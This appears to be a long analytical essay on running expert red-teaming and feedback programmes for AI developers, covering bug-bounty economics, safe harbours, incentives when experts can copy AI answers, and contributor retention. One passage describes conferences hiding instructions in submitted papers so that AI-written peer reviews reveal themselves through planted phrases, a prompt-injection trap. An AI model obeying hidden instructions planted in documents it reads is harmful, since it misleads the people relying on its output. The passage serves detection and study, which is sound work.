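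Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, and that AI had played some part in every one. The project was still receiving about ten a day during one week in October, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. On 26 October, curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders could help assess them. Attackers can see those reports too. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg sees no way to avoid this, but he keeps high-severity flaws private so that attackers learn only of the less harmful ones. He thinks it unlikely that someone will post a severe flaw in public by mistake, because reporters almost never understate how serious a flaw is.

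In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Maintainers confirmed five, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing, and Stenberg was considering leaving the service if the findings remained so trivial. Under its policy, curl still offers no rewards.

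A bounty makes sense when finding flaws takes a lot of skilled time. AI has made finding software flaws much cheaper, so the scarce work is now deciding which reports matter and fixing the flaws. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which a $315 AI scan produced 3,560 findings that would cost $128,000 to review at half an hour each.

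A medical programme could face the same imbalance. Reviewing 1,000 AI-assisted reports would cost $75,000 if each took an obstetrician half an hour at $150 an hour. If 11% of the reports described a real safety fault, matching the share of real vulnerabilities in the batch sent to curl, the programme would spend about $680 on review for each real fault, before paying any bounty. It should therefore hire reviewers before it advertises prizes, and stop accepting new reports when the reviewers fall behind.

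An AI red-teaming programme can also limit how many reports each person has open, as curl does by allowing each contributor two proposed code changes at a time. In TopCoder's contests, entrants may challenge a rival's solution after the programming ends. They gain 50 points if they expose a fault and lose 25 if they don't, so a challenge is worth making only if the chance of being right is above one in three. A red-teaming programme could similarly give each verified expert some points at the start and deduct a few for careless reports, which would discourage guessing without charging anyone money.

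Finally, the developer can run the AI tools itself and save its bounties for faults they miss. Experts would need access to the same tools to check a finding before spending a day on it. This would reduce duplicates and direct the money towards faults that take the obstetrician's knowledge to find.

### Legal risk for outside testers

Reporting a fault in a medical model takes an obstetrician an unpaid hour, which makes it a volunteer's dilemma, and she may also be penalised for testing the model. Testing it without an invitation may break its terms of service, and the developer could close the account she uses at work. US laws against unauthorised access to computers and against bypassing digital locks are a further risk, though it is unclear how far they apply to someone typing questions into a chatbot.

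*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that such risks discourage independent research, and asks developers for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the developer's rules for disclosing faults. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that testing. Universities or other outside bodies could vouch for researchers, so that the developer doesn't choose who evaluates it.

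Some developers already promised to protect people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as leaks of customer data. Those promises often didn't cover people who reported dangerous answers from a model, and some companies kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, so an obstetrician could follow the published rules and still not know whether she was protected.

In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of AI research from the rule against bypassing digital locks, partly because terms of service and account bans seemed to be the larger obstacles. Developers can remove those obstacles themselves.

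A safe harbour protects the tester but doesn't ensure that her report reaches everyone who needs it. Models from three companies made the labetalol mistake, so a report to one developer would have left the other two models unchanged. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared system that sends each report to all the affected companies. The obstetrician would then write only one report, but developers would have to agree on who pays for the shared system, since each would prefer that a competitor did.

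Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, commits companies not to retaliate against outside evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure procedure. Companies also agree not to train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission, which should appeal to experts who fear that their red-teaming will help replace them. However, these promises cover evaluators whom the company has accepted, and the relevant part of the code concerns large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, so it offers little to an uninvited obstetrician with a complaint about labetalol.

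The bug bounty platform HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. HackerOne's clients can choose whether to adopt it, so testers still have to check each developer's policy. A safe harbour would not protect a tester who put a real patient's details into a prompt. A programme should give experts invented cases, or a secure way to remove identifying details from real ones, and state in writing which systems they may test.

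### When testers depend on the developer

A tester with legal protection can still depend on the developer for income. If the obstetrician earns $30,000 a year from the developer, and a damaging report would raise her chance of losing that work by ten percentage points, the report costs her $3,000 in expected income, which is more than a $2,000 bounty. She can protect her income without lying, by describing a dangerous answer as "suboptimal" or spending her time on faults that nobody will find embarrassing.

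The developer has its own reasons to prefer a mild report. Ren and colleagues point out that publishing red-teaming results can damage a company's reputation. A developer that judges its own bounty also saves money whenever it rejects a report or lowers its severity rating. If the findings are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the company treated them fairly, though secrecy is sensible for a method that could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological risks in GPT-5 offered $25,000 for the first complete success and required entrants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

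Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat offer unusually good evidence on how to fix this. Factories there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly moved some factories to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories in turn reduced their pollution.

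The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much of the result depended on who paid. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of medical advice. Still, AI developers could copy most of the arrangement. Several could pay into a fund run by a medical society, which would choose the obstetricians, set their fees and have a second expert recheck a sample of cases. The society would also decide how serious each fault was and when to publish it. A developer could still run its own bounty and compare its findings with the fund's to get some idea of what its regular testers leave out.

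## Checking effort when experts can copy the AI's answer

A programme can usually learn something about an expert's effort by having a colleague recheck some of her work. This is much harder when an AI system can do most of the work for her. If its answers are right 99 times in 100, an obstetrician who copies them will pass nearly every recheck without reading the cases.

Copying also defeats the purpose of hiring her. All three models in the labetalol case presented the drug as forbidden, so a reference answer copied from any of them would record that mistake as expert opinion. The developer might then train a model on that answer, or conclude that a model's answers match those of obstetricians.

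### Why a bonus for accuracy stops buying effort

Suppose a developer shows the obstetrician a series of AI answers and asks her to correct any that are wrong. Checking an answer takes her four minutes, worth $10 at $150 an hour, and when she checks she always finds any error. The developer pays a bonus for each final answer that is correct.

If she approves an answer unread, she still earns the bonus whenever the AI was right. Checking gains her something only when it was wrong, so she checks only if

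bonus × (1 − AI accuracy) ≥ cost of checking

The bonus must be at least $100 when the AI is 90% accurate and $1,000 when it is 99% accurate. Because the expert also earns it on answers that needed no correction, at 99% accuracy the developer would pay $100,000 for 100 answers and get one error corrected, although the checking took only $1,000 worth of her time. In principle, the developer could recover the difference by charging her $990 an answer for the chance to earn $1,000, but few experts would agree to that.

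Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school in the US call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, managers may rationally respond by adopting AI more slowly, by letting it work alone and accepting some failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people attentive.

Oversight is cheaper when people know where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose the 99% accurate model makes all its errors in answers about twins, which are a tenth of the total. Its accuracy on those is 90%, so a $100 bonus is enough. The developer then pays $1,000 for ten answers instead of $100,000 for a hundred, and still gets the error corrected.

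Experiments with people support part of this theory. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people doing an online fact-checking task put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But they gave its predictions too little weight overall, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not raise raters' overall accuracy, with or without AI help. It seemed to help on harder items, but that result was barely statistically significant.

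Redesigning the bonus doesn't solve the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI improves. With a fixed bonus per correct answer, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. For more complicated schemes, such as a large prize for a perfect batch, the proof guarantees only that it grows at least in proportion to log(1/p) if the expert is indifferent to risk. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy multiplies the first minimum by ten and doubles the second. The proof also covers random spot checks and payments for agreeing with other experts.

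### Planting wrong suggestions

Yin, Su and Li's remedy is to show the expert more errors. The developer randomly replaces some of the AI's suggestions with wrong ones, say with a one-in-ten chance for each item. The expert knows the rate but not which suggestions are planted. The developer already knows the right answers to those items, so it can tell whether she corrected them.

With a 99% accurate AI, 10 of every 100 suggestions are now planted errors, and about 0.9 of the other 90 are genuine errors. The obstetrician sees an error 10.9% of the time, so a bonus of about $92 ($10/0.109) makes checking worthwhile.

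| AI accuracy | Bonus needed without planted errors | Bonus needed with errors planted in a tenth of items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $100 | $53 |
| 99% | $1,000 | $92 |
| 99.9% | $10,000 | $99 |

Paying $92 for each of 100 correct answers would still cost $9,200. The scheme Yin and colleagues propose is cheaper because it pays the bonus only when she corrects a planted error. The bonus has to be $100 however accurate the AI is, but she earns it about ten times in 100 answers. The total of $1,000 just covers the cost of her checking.

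In their full model, the expert chooses how hard to look instead of simply checking or not. In the simplest version, effort e is the share of errors she catches and costs her e²/2. She then chooses

e = ρb

where ρ is the share of items with planted errors and b is the bonus, in the same units as the cost. The AI's accuracy does not appear in the formula, so she looks just as hard when the AI improves.

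In the model, an expert who doesn't check accepts the suggestion. This assumption is a serious weakness when she only has to mark answers as safe or unsafe, because she could reverse every label without reading anything, correct all ten planted errors, and collect her $1,000. To prevent this, the developer could also include ten suggestions it knows are right and deduct $100 for each one she reverses. The problem is smaller when she has to write the correct answer herself.

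The obstetrician must also be unable to recognise the planted errors. The developer can create errors by altering good suggestions, but a dose changed by 2% may still be medically acceptable, and a dose multiplied by ten is obviously wrong. The developer can avoid both problems by reusing real AI mistakes that experts later corrected, if it has enough of them. If she can recognise some of the planted errors, the incentive is weaker but still exists. For example, if she thinks a normal-looking item has only an 8% chance of being planted, the bonus has to rise from $100 to $125. If she can recognise every planted error at a glance, she has no reason to check anything else.

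Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on a 2020 US election survey and on protein data. Combined with a method for choosing which items to send to people, it matched the precision of the alternatives at about 80% lower cost on the survey and 70% lower on the protein data. However, the annotators were simulated and chose their effort by the rule the model assumes. The scheme still beat the alternatives when the simulated annotators responded only 25–75% as strongly to the bonus as the design assumed. This suggests that the scheme can tolerate errors in its settings, but it doesn't show how doctors would react to being shown false advice.

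### The cost in time and trust

Planting errors at a one-in-ten rate uses a tenth of the obstetricians' reviewing time. In a programme that buys 1,000 hours at $150 an hour, that costs $15,000, plus the cost of preparing the errors. In return, the developer can estimate how many genuine errors each expert misses, because one who catches eight of ten planted errors probably misses about a fifth of similar genuine ones.

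Planting errors in only 1% of items would cut the cost of lost time to $1,500, but the bonus would have to be $1,000. She would still earn an average of $10 an answer, but more than a third of batches of 100 would contain no planted errors and pay no bonus. An expert who relies on the income may not want her pay to depend so much on chance.

The loss of trust is harder to estimate. An obstetrician who discovers by accident that the developer has been planting dangerous advice may wonder what else it hasn't told her. She may also come to think the AI is worse than it is and overrule correct answers, which would worsen the overconfidence seen in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's experiment. The developer can avoid the first problem by telling her before she starts that it plants errors and how often. This doesn't weaken the incentive, since the scheme works only if she expects planted errors.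 The developer should also show her each planted error after she submits the batch, so that if she approved a wrong dose, she doesn't go on thinking it is correct.

Researchers have had a similar argument about hidden prompts meant to catch AI-written peer reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes one researcher who calls them a "poor mechanism" and thinks people blame reviewers too much. Nihar Shah, who led one such effort, reports overwhelming support, though reviewers who lost papers because of it may disagree.

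### How often people submit AI-written work

Experts can also copy from an AI system that the developer didn't provide. Estimates from 2023 that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used AI for a summarising task are out of date, because both the models and the platforms have changed. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey on two platforms in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use by 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. The choice of platform clearly mattered, even with such small samples (the 95% intervals are roughly 2–19% and 70–93%). Participants earned $1.25, and few were likely to be domain experts.

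The best evidence about experts comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Some reviewers for its 2026 edition agreed not to use AI. In each submitted paper, the organisers hid instructions for an AI system to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had promised not to use AI. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every case.

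The 795 were about 1% of all reviews. That total includes reviews by people who were allowed some AI help, so the rate among those who had promised to avoid it must have been higher. The trap also missed anyone who reworded the AI's text or removed the instructions, and reviewers could have known about the instructions for most of the review period. The conference rejected 497 papers because of these violations. Some specialists broke the rule even when their own papers were at stake, so a vendor can't assume that a degree and a signed contract will prevent similar violations.

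Paid contractors also use AI to do their tasks, but no one seems to have published how often doctors or lawyers do. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. One saw people use AI "all the time" and said that "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using it and lost the job. Mercor, which employed two of the three, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

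It is difficult to confirm that a contractor has copied an AI's answer. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, people who review contractors' work should not use AI detectors because "they are not reliable". Reviewers are meant to judge the overall pattern instead, and not to tell workers why they are under suspicion, since that would help them hide their use of AI. An innocent contractor would therefore struggle to defend herself.

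Fast completion is a doubtful sign of AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 gave unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking people directly also has limits, since all the Prolific participants denied using AI, including those whose behaviour suggested otherwise.

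Xu and Malkin had more success with records of copying and pasting. They flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted in long passages from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every written question. They could not confirm who had used AI, and someone who wrote their answers in a separate program could be wrongly flagged. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of the answers were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

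Even a fairly good detector can wrongly flag many honest experts. Suppose 80 of 1,000 rubrics are AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of honest work. It flags 64 AI-written rubrics and 46 honest ones, so about 42% of its flags are wrong. A programme should treat a flag as a reason to talk to the expert about the case, and dismiss her only on stronger evidence. It also has to define what it forbids. The OpenAI document bans reviewers from using even Grammarly and AI translation, but some obstetricians may need help only with their English. Santy and colleagues argue that AI use is harmful mainly when it replaces a person's own input, and they oppose policing it aggressively.

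### Known answers, second opinions, audits and reasons

Many programmes mix in items with known answers. These catch people who click at random, but an expert who copies a 99% accurate AI has an 82% chance of getting 20 out of 20. The developer therefore needs items that current AI systems get wrong, and has to replace them as the systems improve.

Experts can also fail a check because they honestly disagree with the official answer. If that answer reflects one school of obstetrics, a good doctor from another school fails. If the programme keeps only items on which a panel agreed, it learns who is careful on easy cases, but it usually needs the most help with disputed ones. The official answers can also be wrong, as many were in Humanity's Last Exam.

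Comparing an expert's answer with a second expert's independent answer requires no official answer, but it doubles the cost. Disagreement is also weak evidence that the first expert was careless. In the small comparison of AI-written research reports described earlier, an AI judge matched individual experts more often than the experts matched one another. Taken at face value, this result means that someone who submitted the AI's verdicts would have looked more reliable than an honest expert. Settling disputes by majority vote makes this worse, because two people who copied the same system can outvote the one who read the case.

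In an audit, a senior expert examines a random sample of answers in more depth. If the auditor looks only for wrong answers, audits have the same problem as the accuracy bonus. Suppose she audits 5% of answers and the AI is wrong in 1%. An expert who copies the AI will be caught on one answer in 2,000, so the penalty would have to be $20,000 to outweigh the $10 the expert saves each time. If the auditor instead asks how the expert reached the answer, and this exposes copying half the time, a penalty of $400 is enough, and losing future work could easily cost the expert that much.

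An auditor may also mark down a colleague just for holding a different view. The auditor should therefore judge whether a competent obstetrician could have reached the colleague's answer from the facts of the case, and a second auditor should review any finding that could lead to someone losing her place.

Written reasons work best when experts disagree, because they can show whether a doctor considered the asthma and accepted the risk or overlooked it. But graders may still favour reasoning that leads to their own conclusion, and experts can copy fluent reasons from an AI. Five minutes of writing also costs $12.50 at $150 an hour, more than the $10 check it is meant to verify. It therefore makes sense to ask for reasons on a sample of difficult items and follow up a few with a short call. An expert who did the work should be able to explain whether her answer would change if the patient's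 asthma were mild.

### Peer prediction with two obstetricians

Peer prediction pays experts according to how their answers relate to one another's, so nobody needs to know the truth. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced one form in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), which pays each person for how well her report predicts a colleague's. The organiser must know how people's opinions are usually related. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a version that needs less prior knowledge, and a simplified form works as follows.

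Two obstetricians separately mark AI answers as safe or unsafe. If the developer paid them whenever their marks matched, both could mark everything safe and always get paid. The developer therefore scores them by how often their marks match on the same answer, minus how often one's mark on an answer matches the other's mark on a different answer. This gives them credit only for agreement that depends on what the answer contains.

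Suppose 20% of the answers are unsafe, and a doctor who reads carefully is right 90% of the time. The developer multiplies the difference in matching rates by $50:

| What both doctors do | Match on the same answer | Match on different answers | Pay per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read carefully | 82% | 62% | $10.24 |
| Mark everything safe | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Copy the same 99% accurate AI | 100% | 67% | $16.36 |

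The scheme defeats lazy agreement, since careful reading earns slightly more than the $10 it costs. But it rewards copying the AI's answer even more. If one doctor reads carefully and the other copies, the one who copies earns $12.54 for no work, and she gains by copying whether her colleague reads or copies. The method can't distinguish two people who understood the case from two who consulted the same source.

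It might still work where experts have no access to AI, such as in a supervised room, or where they know something about the case that the AI doesn't. Even then, it discourages unusual but honest opinions. Suppose 80% of obstetricians would call a disputed answer unsafe and 20% would call it safe. A doctor in the minority matches a randomly chosen colleague 20% of the time if she is honest and 80% if she reports the majority view. If she can tell which answers are disputed, she has a reason to hide a disagreement the developer ought to hear about.

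### When an expert cares what the AI learns

All these checks are meant to catch experts who want to save effort. An expert with a stake in the outcome may read every case carefully and then misreport what she thinks. This strategic feedback differs from withholding, in which she leaves something out. An expert who misreports in this way passes tests with planted errors because she is paying attention, and she can be as accurate as anyone on questions where she has no stake.

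Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) presents a standard model of advice from someone with a stake in the decision. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of every 100 patients with a certain symptom its AI should refer to an obstetrician. Every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be right. The obstetrician knows the right number, but she wants the AI to refer 10 more because referrals bring her work.

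If the developer believed her, she would add 10. If it expected this and subtracted 10, she would add 20, and so on, so the developer can't rely on any exact figure. At best, she can credibly say whether the number is below or above 30. The developer then uses the middle of whichever range she reports, 15 or 65. If the right number is exactly 30, she wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 she prefers 15, and above 30 she prefers 65, so she never gains by lying about the range.

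The developer has paid an expert who knows the exact number, but has learned only which of two ranges it falls in. The expert could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges if she wanted only one extra referral, but she could convey nothing if she wanted 25 or more. Paying her to think harder wouldn't help, because she already knows the answer.

The model has a single adviser and a developer that knows her bias but can never check the truth. A developer with many experts can do better by using the median of their figures instead of the average. If five doctors honestly favour 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 referrals, the one who favours 60 can raise the average from 40 to 48 by answering 100, but the median stays at 40. The median doesn't help if most of the doctors share the same interest.

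At least one contractor has reported giving deliberately bad feedback. The contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst answer to sabotage training and at other times choosing at random without looking. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were also rating. This is a single anonymous account, and it describes sabotage more than an attempt to steer a model for profit. There seems to be no documented case of domain experts slanting feedback to protect their profession, but probably few programmes have looked for it.

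The programme can check the direction of an expert's errors for signs of copying, random clicking or self-interest. Errors from copying should match the AI's, and errors from random clicking should show no pattern. Suppose 17 of an obstetrician's 20 errors on referral questions favour more referrals, which would benefit her. By chance alone, 17 or more would go that way only about once in 800 times. She may still be sincere, because a doctor who has seen a rare disaster will often prefer caution. The programme could put the same questions to retired obstetricians or to salaried ones whose income doesn't depend on referrals. If they lean the same way, the cause is more likely to be medical caution than self-interest.

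## Measuring and reducing the loss of contributors

An obstetrician who passes these checks is worth keeping, because the programme would otherwise have to find, test and train a replacement. Suppose this costs $500 for each new expert, and 80% of the people working in one month also work in the next. Everyone works in the first month, 80% in the second, 64% in the third, and so on. If r is the monthly retention rate, the average number of months an expert stays is

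1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If recruiting an expert costs $500 and 80% of experts stay from one month to the next, an expert stays for five months on average, so the programme spends $100 on recruitment for each month of work. At 90% retention, the average stay is ten months and the cost is $50. The cost per month of work is $500 × (1 − r), where r is the monthly retention rate, so each extra percentage point of retention saves $5 per expert per month. A scheme that raised retention from 80% to 90% would pay for itself if it cost less than $50 per expert per month.

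### Why a headcount hides attrition

Two vendors can each have 500 obstetricians and differ greatly in attrition, the loss of contributors over time. Suppose each recruit costs $500. A vendor that keeps 90% of its obstetricians each month needs 50 recruits a month to stay at 500, which costs $25,000. One that keeps 80% needs 100 recruits, which costs $50,000.

The number of registered accounts is even less informative. *Quantifying online citizen science* found that Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify images for scientists, had 2.3 million accounts in June 2021, but only 20,748 (about 0.9%) were active that month. On eBird, where birdwatchers record sightings, 49% of accounts were active that month.

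To measure attrition, a programme can follow a cohort, meaning everyone who joined in the same month. In this invented example, the headcount more than quadruples while the programme gets steadily worse at keeping new people:

| Joined in | Working in January | February | March | April | Worked a second month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 100 | 80 | 72 | 68 | 80% |
| February | | 120 | 84 | 71 | 70% |
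| March | | | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| April | | | | 200 | Not yet known |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 306 | 429 | |

Only 68 of the 570 recruits (12%) have worked a fourth month, but this figure understates retention because most recruits joined too recently to have reached one. Survival analysis corrects for this by counting each person only in the months when the programme could observe them. Of the 370 people who joined by March, 254 worked a second month (69%). Of those 254, 164 had joined by February, and 143 of them worked a third month (87%). Of those 143, 72 had joined in January, and 68 of them worked a fourth (94%). Multiplying the three rates gives a 57% chance that a recruit will work a fourth month.

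The retention rates rise because the people most likely to leave go first. Putting the first rate, 69%, into the formula 1/(1 − r) gives an expected stay of about three months. If those who remained kept leaving at the slower fourth-month rate, the average would be more than twelve months.

The programme also has to decide when someone has left. The rate should include only people who had work available, because a contractor whose vendor cancelled her project hasn't chosen to leave. Some people who stop are only taking a break. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) studied core developers, the few people who do most of the work on an open-source project, in 18 organisations. All of them took at least one break, and 45% stopped for a year or more, according to *Myth*, a later review by Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024). Those who had left had a 35–55% chance of returning. The 2021 study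 compared each person's absence with her usual rhythm, which is better than using a fixed cut-off. Three weeks of inactivity is a bad sign from an obstetrician who normally works every Tuesday, but not from one who works every other month.

### How Wikipedia lost its newcomers

*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that English Wikipedia's active editors, those making at least five edits in a month, peaked at 56,400 in March 2007. The number then fell for years before levelling off at roughly 30,000 in the mid-2010s.

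*MoodBar* (2014) cites an analysis showing that editors were leaving sooner. Of the people who reached ten edits in 2004, about 40% were still editing a year later, compared with about 10% of those who did in 2009.

One possible reason was that later newcomers were worse. To check, Halfaker and colleagues had volunteers rate the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year without seeing the dates. The share who seemed to be acting in good faith fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, but then stayed about the same. Wikipedia's treatment of good-faith newcomers then changed. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share who had an edit reversed in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover.

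Each percentage is based on only about 80 people, so the 14-point fall has a margin of error of around 12 points, though the low rates in later years make chance an unlikely explanation. First-session reversals can't explain most of the fall. They affected an extra 12 newcomers in every 100, and only about a quarter of those would otherwise have stayed, so even if all of them left, the survival rate would have dropped by about 3 points. Some of the rest may have come from deleted articles, later rejections and the growing number of rules. Halfaker and colleagues also found that survival fell over time for reasons their measures of rejection did not capture.

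Among good-faith Wikipedia newcomers with otherwise similar first sessions, those whose edits were reversed had about 40% lower odds of staying. The odds seemed lower still when an experienced editor had used a semi-automated tool to reject the edit, although that estimate is imprecise. One such tool, Huggle, let people judge edits very quickly. When newcomers asked on an article's discussion page why their edit had been reversed, Huggle users replied 7% of the time, compared with 53% for users of Twinkle, a tool built into the normal website.

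A data vendor could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose an obstetrician's first rubric comes back marked "does not meet standard" and nobody answers her question about it. The vendor saves ten minutes of a reviewer's time but has to spend another $500 if she leaves. A contributor who has clearly tried should get a specific reason for the rejection, a chance to correct the work, and the name of a person who will reply.

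### Most volunteers come once, and a few do most of the work

Sauermann and Franzoni, in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, followed 100,386 participants in seven Zooniverse projects through each project's first 180 days. The volunteers gave 129,540 hours, which would have cost about $1.55 million at the $12 an hour that US universities typically paid student research assistants. In the average project, only 27% of participants came back for a second day. The other 73% did just 15% of the work, so losing the volunteers who returned would have removed 85% of it.

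The most active 10% of people did 79% of the work on average, ranging from 71% to 88% across projects. This makes ordinary retention rates misleading. If a programme has 100 experts with the same distribution of work and five of the top ten leave, it keeps 95% of its people but loses about 40% of its output. The programme could catch this by also measuring the share of last month's accepted work that came from people still active this month. In this example, that share would be about 60%.

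Even committed volunteers gradually visited less often. Among those active on at least seven days, the average gap between visits grew from 5.2 days after the first visit to 8.3 days before the seventh. People who joined in a project's first week supplied a third of all the hours. Later recruits did not make up for the decline in these early volunteers' work, even though publicity produced spikes in new members, including one around the time of an article in Time magazine.

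Paid doctors have already passed a test and signed a contract, so more than 27% of them should come back. Their work may also be less concentrated if the vendor limits each person's hours. The Zooniverse figures are therefore more useful as a reason to measure both kinds of retention than as a forecast.

### Why experienced open-source developers stop

Established contributors often leave because something changes in their lives. For *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?* (FLOSS is free/libre open-source software), Miller, Widder and colleagues contacted 702 people who had been very active on GitHub for at least 18 months and then almost completely stopped. They asked one open question about why each person had stopped. Of the 151 who replied, about 70% mentioned work or study. The most common answer, from 37 people, was a new job that didn't support open-source work. Another 24 had lost interest,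 23 had no time for personal reasons, and 16 mentioned a lack of support from peers.

The reasons depended partly on when people worked. Of those who contributed mostly in office hours, 19% said they had left the job in which they did open-source work, while none of those who worked mainly at night and on weekends said this. The exact shares are uncertain because the other 551 people did not reply. Also, anyone who left after an argument may have preferred to mention a new job.

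Scientists give similar answers. Sun, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Sustainable Communities in Scientific OSS*, surveyed 80 people who had stopped contributing to a family of astronomy programs. Of these, 52 had shifted the focus of their work, for instance because they had graduated or left academia. Most had joined to fix something they needed for their own research, so once they no longer used the software, appeals to community spirit would probably have done little to keep them.

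Burnout is more prominent when researchers directly ask people who maintain projects. *Maintainer burnout is real*, from the software company Sonar, reports that 22% of surveyed maintainers had quit at least one project and another 36% had considered it. They cited competing priorities (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%), and 38% said the pay wasn't enough to make the work worthwhile. Respondents could give several reasons, and many had not quit, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Miller's.

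A project can collapse when it depends on one person. Nourry and colleagues examined 36,464 GitHub projects and found that nearly 90% had at some point lost all their core developers, usually just one person. Only 27% of those projects attracted a new core developer. The sample included many small projects, and the method counted a developer as gone after a year without changes, even if the software was finished. Popular projects do better. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) cites a study of 1,932 popular projects in which 315 (16%) lost their core developers and 128 of those recovered.

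A programme can prepare for obstetricians changing jobs by asking them every few months whether they expect their circumstances to change, and by offering a smaller contract to someone who is about to become head of a department. It should also avoid depending on one person for any rare specialty. If each expert has a 90% chance of staying from one month to the next, a programme's only expert on twin pregnancies has a 28% chance of remaining after a year. With two such experts, the chance that at least one remains is 49%, and with three it is 63%. These figures assume that the experts leave independently, so they shouldn't all come from the same hospital.

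### Welcomes, mentors and other attempts to keep people

Wikipedia has tried many ways of helping newcomers, with mixed results. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, review the main ones:

| What newcomers got | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A personal welcome from a group working on one subject | Their editing declined more slowly |
| A generic invitation | Their editing declined faster |
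| An invitation to the Teahouse, where experienced editors answer questions | More of them continued editing |
| MoodBar, a button for telling experienced editors how editing was going | Retention rose slightly |
| The Wikipedia Adventure, a tutorial in the form of a game | No significant increase in contributions |
| The Newcomer Homepage, with suggested tasks and help | Slightly more people made a first edit, but no more stayed |

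The Homepage result is the most sobering because it comes from a controlled experiment with 244,060 people on 27 Wikipedias, described in *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023). The Teahouse result also comes from a randomised trial. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) presents the Teahouse as a place for social support as well as questions, which may partly explain why it did better than a page of tasks. Symbolic awards, covered earlier, also helped newcomers stay.

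Zhou and colleagues studied a system that assigns a volunteer mentor to every new account on English Wikipedia. They compared newcomers who received a reply to their first question with similar newcomers who did not, using 164 characteristics recorded beforehand. Among 34,073 newcomers who asked between 2021 and 2026, they estimate that a reply raised the share who edited an article in the next 14 days from about 20% to 22%. On these figures, mentors have to answer about 56 newcomers for one more to edit an article in that period. The estimate is only half as large when the 14 days start at the same moment for both groups. Because replies were not assigned at random, unrecorded differences between the groups could also account for some of the effect.

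The effect was 3.4 percentage points for questions about rules and 2.4 for specific how-to questions, with no detectable effect for people who didn't know what to work on. People who received quicker or more relevant replies went on to edit more, though they may have asked better questions. Roughly a quarter of questions got no reply in every year of the study, so the easiest improvement may be to answer those too. In an expert programme, a mentor could explain how to weight the items in a rubric, but an obstetrician who asks what to do next needs to be given a task.

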